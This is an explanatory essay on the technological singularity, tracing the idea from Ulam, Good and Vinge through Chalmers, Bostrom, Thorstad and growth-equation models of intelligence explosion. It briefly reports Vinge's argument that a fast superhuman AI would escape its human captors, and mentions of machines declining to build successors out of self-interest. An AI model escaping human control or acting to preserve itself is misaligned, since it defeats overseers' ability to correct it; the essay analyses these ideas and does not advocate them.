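# The technological singularity and transhumanism: intelligence explosion, self-improvement and the limits of prediction

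## What does "the singularity" mean, and who proposed it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow or predict. In the usual story, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and repeated rounds eventually produce a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Much of its early audience came from transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence.

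The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* gives the original sense as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops producing meaningful results, as the equations of gravity do for the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology have used the word for two different things, a curve that shoots upwards and a point past which a model gives no usable answers, often without noticing which they meant.

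### From von Neumann to Vinge

In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memoir of his late friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence long and does not concern thinking machines. Ulam did not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", though later writers credit von Neumann. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function takes almost every value, however close to the point you look. Both men knew the term, but Ulam did not indicate that he meant it technically.

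The statistician Irving John Good brought thinking machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Nobody built one by then, but today's leading AI systems do use large artificial neural networks.

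Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, connected Good's machine with the word "singularity". In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a 900-word article in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The article used the image of a black hole, and Vinge's worry was partly professional. He complained that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

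The fuller statement came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to intelligence beyond the human:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhuman;
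- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. On that basis, Vinge expected the event within thirty years. To make the dates specific, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

He argued by analogy that change would be fast. Natural selection tests designs in the world, one generation at a time. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals.

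Vinge considered that the singularity might never happen. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people supposed. If so, the machines of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of a brain, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further progress needed. But he argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings so much military and economic advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else achieves it first.

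He also did not believe that people could keep such a machine confined. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, it would surely find a way to escape. This argument assumes only what he called "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in quality. For comparison, a dog's mind running at very high speed might still not reach a single human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life.

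Half the essay covers ways to reach superhuman intelligence by enhancing people, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. He thought this would probably be much easier than building a mind from scratch, and noted that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He had hoped it would also be safer, but could not convince himself. He thought amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", because humans have evolved over millions of years to be competitive. In his best case, humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly, but even that world seemed to him too alien to fit ordinary notions of good and evil.

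Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from von Neumann's, which he thought referred to ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

### The mailing lists of the 1990s

The people who took up the idea most eagerly were already talking about living forever. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, says only 50 copies were printed. An email list followed in 1991, and More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) credits the institute's list with giving many people their first exposure to transhumanist views. Bostrom and David Pearce started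 a broader organization, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998.

Transhumanists disagreed about the singularity. Bostrom reported that some thought it likely, while others doubted that progress in AI would ever bring very sudden, dramatic change. The Extropians also disagreed about what the word meant. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, described the singularity as the time when technological progress will be at its fastest, before physical limits slow it down. On this account, it is "singular" only in that it happens once.

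In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to bring order to the list's discussion by limiting it to Vinge's version of the singularity. The posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include a reply in which Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues a while longer, and once it exists, it will yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point mentions speed. Vinge did think a very "hard takeoff" (an abrupt transition) was the most likely outcome, but he ranked second the possibility that there would be no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up, saying that as far as he could see, Vinge's concept came to "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that the dramatic opinions about timing and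 pace were not part of it and had not been defended. His complaint is fair, and it also applies to a lot of later writing.

Others on the list wanted to work on bringing the singularity about rather than debate it. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky 1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued with Hanson in the 1998 thread, announced a new mailing list for people interested in making it happen "as fast as possible". He wanted investors, researchers and practical proposals. His rules barred some subjects, including "whether a future is desirable in principle", which people could still discuss on the Extropians list.

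The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He extended exponential trends in computing and other technologies, and predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

### Three schools, and a claim that belongs to none of them

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI research organisation he founded, Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. He was annoyed that people mixed the three together into what he called "Singularity paste".

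The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

Vinge belongs to the event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no signal escapes. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from the present, with changes far beyond new gadgets. Its strong claim adds that you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

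Yudkowsky placed himself with Good, in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that it reaches superintelligence before meeting any physical limit.

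Yudkowsky noted that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (computing power doubles roughly every two years) to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. That person assumes that the future stays predictable after the new minds arrive, which contradicts Vinge, and that those minds don't speed up progress, which contradicts Good.

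Chess shows how one school's claim could be true without the others. Suppose chess programs search twice as many positions every two years, as predicted, but still lose to strong players. Change is accelerating, but no program outthinks the experts or improves itself. Now suppose one clever idea produces an unbeatable program overnight, and nobody ever improves on it. Nobody could have predicted it from past trends, and it starts no cycle of self-improvement, but spectators can't predict its next move, which is the event-horizon claim. Or suppose a program rewrites itself over a weekend, each version better at rewriting than the last, in jumps that fit no earlier trend. That is an intelligence explosion, but everybody can still confidently predict that the program will win.

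People still confuse the different meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but also that the transition was part of one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point. In Yudkowsky's scheme, that view counts as accelerating change, whereas Vinge popularized the term for a different idea.

Which evidence matters depends on the kind of claim someone is making. The intelligence explosion is a claim about mechanism, that self-improvement enables further self-improvement. Accelerating change is largely a reading of the historical record, which people use to support the mechanism or a date. The event horizon is a claim about prediction. The 2007 scheme does not cover what people ought to do about any of this. Good, Vinge and the Yudkowsky of 1999 all expected machines that improve themselves. Good wrote that human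 survival depended on building one early. Vinge said he would be more comfortable regarding the event from a thousand years' distance. Yudkowsky wanted it as soon as possible. Measurements showing that AI research is speeding up would therefore bear on the mechanism, but would do little to resolve the disagreement between these three men.

### How training works, and three shapes of growth

Current arguments about the mechanism concern neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. For a language model, the training program feeds in text, has the network predict the next word or fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then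 usually have the model attempt tasks such as writing code, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. After that, they can run as many copies of the finished model as their chips allow.

All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per fragment of text. For example, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip performing 500 trillion operations a second would take about 380 years to train it, while 20,000 such chips working together with no loss of speed would take about a week.

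Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute AI methods need to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach some test score and this year's need 50, efficiency has doubled. A laboratory that also doubles its chips in the same year can train as though it had four times last year's compute.

The distinction matters for self-improvement because the two sources of progress move at different speeds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates a feedback loop through software from loops through chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round ends when a new model finishes training, whereas increasing chip production requires building factories.

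Whether such a loop explodes depends on the kind of growth it produces. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so its percentage rate stays constant. Bostrom's 2005 figure for the world economy in modern times was a doubling about every fifteen years, or growth of a little under 5 per cent a year. Computing power that doubles every two years grows by about 41 per cent a year. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after eight months.

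| Month | Linear (adds 1 every 8 months) | Exponential (doubles every 8 months) | Super-exponential (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 14 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 15 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The last column follows the formula 16/(16 − *t*), where *t* is the month. Its doublings take 8, 4, 2, 1 and then half a month, and those times add up to 16, so infinitely many doublings fit in before month 16. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail or some resource must run short before then. Super-exponential growth need not produce a singularity. A quantity that doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third goes 1, 2, 6, 24, and if the pattern continues, its growth rate keeps rising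 but its value is finite at every date. An exponential curve never has a singularity, however steep it looks. The three columns have the same values at months 0 and 8, so nobody could tell them apart from those two measurements alone.

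## Why would machines that design machines cause an intelligence explosion?

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. The claim about better designs is sound. If people can build such a machine, then the machine, being a better designer, could build one better than itself, provided better machines are possible. But the explosion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the successor manages a further 5 per cent, the next one 2.5 per cent, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. To get an explosion, Good also needed the premise that each improvement makes the next one of the same proportion at least as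 easy, which he neither stated nor argued for.

Good came closest when answering B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no reason for the figure. Even if he was right, his guess covers only the step from ordinary to exceptional intelligence, and the explosion depends on the steps after that.

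Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. In his best-known line, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...".

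### The premises spelled out

A philosopher best known for his work on consciousness later supplied the missing premise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can point to the premise that fails. (He quoted Good's line about the last invention, but stopped just before the condition.)

He used three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Provided that no "defeater" gets in the way, the argument runs:

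1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within a few centuries.

Chalmers allowed such generous time limits that he was defending a much slower process than most singularity enthusiasts expect. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban.

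He offered two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain seems to be a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do so faster. He avoided the dispute over whether such a machine would really think or be conscious by measuring intelligence only by behaviour.

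Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, which is a way of making AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain isn't necessarily more intelligent. Machine learning does seem to be, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

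The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no extendible method exists if, as most mathematicians believe, P ≠ NP. This conjecture says that for some problems, a computer can check an answer quickly but can't find one quickly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) replied that McDermott's standard was far too strict. He required an extendible method to solve ever larger cases of such problems in reasonable time, but an intelligence explosion only requires programs that vastly outperform people. The reply seems right, because people can't solve those problems quickly either.

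Premise 3 is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. If the first AI+ (AI₁) is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator (AI₀), and each system from AI₁ onward can create another at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then AI₄₉ would be more than 100 times as intelligent as AI₀.

The argument depends on the claim that "each later system can do the same". This assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Good left this premise out. It only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, for enough generations. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on this premise.

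Many researchers doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing, so Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that doesn't use the word. It applies to any capacity G, such as programming ability, where having more G makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in another capacity H that people care about, such as doing science. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G explodes and H increases with it. The link between G and H is a substantive assumption, which Chalmers found more plausible for science than for happiness, though a very good designer might still be able to create happy systems.

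He sorted the ways this could fail into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles:** no capacity amplifies itself in the right way. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation.
- **Correlation obstacles:** some capacity explodes, but nothing else of interest rises with it. Machines might become wonderful programmers and remain mediocre at everything else.
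- **Manifestation obstacles:** the capacity exists but nobody uses it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of desire to go on. An AI+ might itself decide that creating a successor is against its interests.

Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently stopped near an upper limit on intelligence. Of the structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion, he took diminishing returns most seriously, but he thought motivational obstacles were the most likely to prevent one. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the government might prevent research that could lead to an intelligence explosion, the consensus was that the United States would not try, because a foreign power would then get there first.

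Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It can't show whether the pattern lasts through dozens of generations of machines. It also isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines had any ability to design further machines, which the loop requires. These objections seem decisive against the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false.

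### How hard is the next improvement?

Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the missing premise in the form of a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit.

Suppose a system has an intelligence of 100 points and does all its own design work, supplying 100 units of effort a month. If each extra point takes 10 units, it gains 10 points in a month, or 10 per cent. When it reaches 200 points, it supplies 200 units a month, and its growth rate depends on how much effort each extra point then requires.

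| Cost of one more point at 200 | Points gained per month | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 40 | 20% |
| 10 units | 20 | 10% |
| 20 units | 10 | 5% |
| 40 units | 5 | 2.5% |

All four systems improve themselves and get better at it, in that they supply more design effort over time, but only the one in the top row has a rising percentage growth rate. Bostrom's explosive case resembles that row, with recalcitrance falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. In Thorstad's account of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

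Bostrom suggested several ways that improvements might become easier to make. Engineers might quickly refine the first brain emulation, give a system far more to read, or run it on more hardware. A single software insight might be enough, or a system's general reasoning might become good enough for it to improve itself. Thorstad accepted that the first three could well happen, but saw no reason to think they would carry a system all the way to superintelligence. He thought the other two restated the hope that an explosion will occur.

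Bostrom also appealed to history. If computing systems doubled in capacity every eighteen months with constant effort, then the same effort added twice as much capacity in each period as in the one before, so recalcitrance fell exactly as the explosive case requires. Thorstad replied that the effort did not stay constant. He cited a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concluded that recalcitrance had risen, and that Bostrom's own model would not produce even exponential growth.

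The correction is right about effort, but its conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. The effort needed for each *doubling* rose eighteenfold, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each *unit*. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew more than two-millionfold over those 43 years. If a doubling took 18 times as much effort at the end but added about two million times as many transistors, the effort per transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. That is a slightly smaller fall than Bostrom assumed, but close enough for his argument to hold if transistors are what matters.

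The same distinction affects Thorstad's most general objection, that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. You catch the easiest fish near the surface first, and then each catch takes longer. He added that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, so clever machines would face it too. This is plausible, but the people fishing in his comparison don't get better as they go. In the second row of the table, going from 100 to 200 points takes 1,000 units of effort and going from 200 to 400 takes 2,000. Each doubling is twice as hard as the last but takes the same time, because the system doing the work has also doubled its output. If the second doubling took 1,500 units, it would be 50 per cent harder than the first and still take less time. Rising difficulty therefore slows the loop only if it grows faster than research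 ability.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call a modern computer 33 million times as intelligent as one from 1972. He cited a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that the computing power used in computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling grew exponentially while performance rose roughly linearly. If intelligence behaves like this, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in hardware.

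How damaging this is depends on the units. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Chalmers had noted that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, will make it fail. So neither a straight line nor an exponential curve on a chart of test scores can settle whether the proportionality thesis is true. The relevant measure is how much more research a better system gets done.

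Thorstad's objection also assumes that extra compute goes into making one system smarter, but it could instead run more copies. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a philosopher co-author, assumes by default that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the co-author presented the paper, doubted this, writing that identical copies share their blind spots and that asking a chatbot for research ideas in five windows doesn't produce ideas five times as good. The co-author replied that copies would work on many different tasks in parallel. He also compared copying one talented engineer with hiring more people, where a company soon runs out of the best candidates and the average gets worse. The commenter agreed that a few copies would give a few times the output, but expected returns to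 diminish after that, because science depends on people who disagree with each other. Both points seem right, but neither is quantified.

### Ceilings, bottlenecks and the burden of proof

Thorstad's remaining objections don't depend on units. An algorithm runs no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. AI research includes slow parts such as mining materials, building factories and generating power, and it would be strange if they all sped up a thousandfold together.

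This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence could arrive over a weekend, but a weaker reason to doubt a more modest explosion, since a process that runs ten times as fast gets through a decade of research in a year. The constraints in Thorstad's factory examples also apply mainly to hardware, and would not slow a loop that runs through software alone.

He also argued that every growth process eventually meets physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much power through a circuit before it overheats. Chalmers accepted that such limits exist, and that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource. But he saw little reason to think human minds are anywhere near what physics permits. Both could be right, because a ceiling far above the human level would stop an explosion without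 preventing superintelligence.

Thorstad first argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion are making an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence. They claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He is right that this is stronger than it sounds. Bostrom expected the change to take anything from minutes to a few years, but even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

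Later defenders have mostly responded by making weaker claims. Davidson and his co-author distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments in its favour and avoids most of the objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a paper that assesses the philosophers' criticism, takes a similar position on the weaker claim. Its abstract describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but a rapid, safety-relevant change in AI capabilities through self-improvement as credible. Thorstad's case is strongest against Bostrom's timetable and much less effective against Chalmers, who allowed decades for each step.

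### One mind or a whole civilisation?

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all describe intelligence as something a single system has and can increase. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected this view in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, environment and set of tasks. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, and people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve anything extraordinary. On Chollet's account, no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own. Civilisation improves minds and tools over generations, and a smarter machine would contribute to that process without taking it over. Chollet added that science already uses its own results to make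 further progress, yet he thought it advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing resources.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that some minds are better than others across a huge range of environments. Humans have been to the Moon, though evolution did not prepare them for it, and no chimpanzee would get there even with a human education. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind had just announced, which did not need the centuries of knowledge humans had accumulated about Go. It learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

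The Go example also supports Chollet's argument. AlphaGo Zero didn't need civilisation's accumulated knowledge because the rules of Go provide a complete environment, which a computer can quickly simulate millions of times. Programming is partly like this, since a computer can run code and check the result, but medicine and chip manufacturing are much less so. But a language model doesn't have to rebuild civilisation's knowledge, because its developers train it on what people have written. Chollet's argument therefore suggests that a system that depends on slow experiments will improve slowly, but it doesn't rule out accelerating self-improvement where feedback is fast.

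Robin Hanson had made a related argument in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated for weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up enormously but denied that one machine or one team would be responsible. Farming and industry both transformed the rate of growth, but no single inventor took over the world, because other people copied the innovations that leaked out, and most progress came from many small improvements in different places. He thought much the same was true of minds, because a capable mind needs a large stock of useful knowledge and methods, and a project that tries to develop all of it alone will fall behind those that trade and borrow.

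Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about how to build a mind to matter far more than the amount of accumulated knowledge. An AI that had those insights could redesign itself, and would gain so much from each change that outsiders might never catch up. The history of language models partly supports both men. A fairly simple, general training method worked across many subjects, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but it works by absorbing text written by millions of people, which fits Hanson's view.

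They disagree about who would have power after an explosion as much as about whether one would occur. If a hundred competing laboratories each contribute small improvements that make the others more productive, Good's loop can run just as fast as it would inside one machine. Bostrom's ratio doesn't distinguish the two cases.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about returns. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years. During that time, natural selection kept finding improvements that were worth the extra energy a larger brain uses, even though it did not itself become more intelligent. If each step towards human intelligence had been drastically harder than the last, the process should have stalled earlier. A designer that gets smarter as it works should have an easier time than natural selection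 did.

This is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers a long stretch of improvement, but it has other possible explanations. Larger brains may have evolved because they helped their owners outwit rivals with slightly smaller ones, in which case the benefits could continue even while the real gains in ability shrank. Culture may account for much of the gap between people and chimpanzees, as Hanson thought. Yudkowsky also devoted a section to a selection effect. Only a species whose evolution succeeded can ask the question, so a run of improvements in its own past may be unrepresentative. The record also stops at the human level. Yudkowsky called the microeconomics of an intelligence explosion an open problem.

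### What is left to measure

Reasoning alone shows that if a machine is better than people at designing machines, and better designs are possible, it can build a better machine than people can. If each generation then improves on the last by at least 10 per cent, and nothing stops the process, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Anyone who accepts this but rejects an intelligence explosion has to expect the gains to shrink or the work to stop.

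Whether the gains shrink depends on how much more research each doubling of AI capability requires than the last, and on how much more research the improved system can do. When research output doubles, the next doubling of capability comes sooner if it requires 50 per cent more research than the last, but later if it requires three times as much. Both quantities have to be measured, because neither follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Good had no way of measuring them in 1965.

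## When does self-improvement keep accelerating, and when does it slow down?

An AI system that does its own research gets better at research as it improves, but it also uses up the easiest discoveries. The usual models combine both effects in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, which most of these models define as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises, in units per year. The constant *k* sets the starting pace. The exponent *p* sets how much a better system speeds up its own improvement. Doubling *A* doubles the speed of improvement if *p* = 1, quadruples it if *p* = 2, and multiplies it by about 1.4 if *p* = 0.5.

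### One exponent, three outcomes

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1). If *p* is less than 1, this rate falls as the technology improves. If *p* equals 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If *p* is greater than 1, the rate rises with every improvement.

The table shows one case of each kind, with *k* = 1 per year and *A* = 1 at the start. All three begin with a growth rate of 100 per cent a year. (At a constant 100 per cent, *A* multiplies by 2.7 in a year rather than 2, because the gains compound continuously.)

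| Year | p = 0.8: (1 + 0.2t)^5 | p = 1: e^t | p = 1.2: (1 − 0.2t)^−5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

Readers can check the formulas with basic calculus. For example, the slope of (1 + 0.2t)^5 is (1 + 0.2t)^4, which is the original expression raised to the power 0.8, as the equation requires.

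The last column reaches infinity because each 32-fold increase in *A* takes half as long as the one before. With *p* = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, which doubles whenever *A* grows 32-fold. The first increase takes 2.5 years, the second 1.25 and the third 0.625, and the total never exceeds 5 years, however many increases follow. With *p* = 0.8, the growth rate halves each time, so the same increases take 5, 10 and 20 years. With *p* = 1, each takes about three and a half years.

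The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that the curve reaches infinity at time *n*. An exponent of 1.2 puts the singularity at year 5, 1.1 at year 10, and 1.01 at year 100. The singularity gets further away as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only when it reaches 1. For decades, growth with *p* = 1.01 would therefore look much like growth with *p* = 0.99, although only the first curve ever reaches infinity.

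### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a research equation in 1995 to explain growth in human economies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is their basic productivity. λ (lambda) measures how much they get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress, because they duplicate work and spend time coordinating. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond. If β is 0.5 and *A* quadruples, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. Jones argued that growth in the real economy had been steady because the number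 of researchers had kept rising.

AI changes the equation because the researchers become a product of the research. If AI systems do all the work, the amount of research labour is the compute they run on, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δC^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the equation from the start of the section, with *k* = δC^λ and *p* = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

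Most of the recent literature uses the ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is 1.5, doubling cumulative research raises efficiency 2.8-fold, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as much AI labour. Doubling cumulative research again takes twice as much research as the last doubling, but the workforce has more than doubled, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold and the next doubling comes later.

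The exponent *p* and the ratio *r* pass 1 together, since *r* is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. But they are different numbers, related by p − 1 = β(r − 1) (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *p* is 1.2 and *r* is 1.5. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, *p* is still 1.2 but *r* is 3. The two are easy to confuse because Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent, while Li and colleagues use it for the ratio. The ratio alone determines whether growth accelerates, but calculating a date also requires β and the starting pace.

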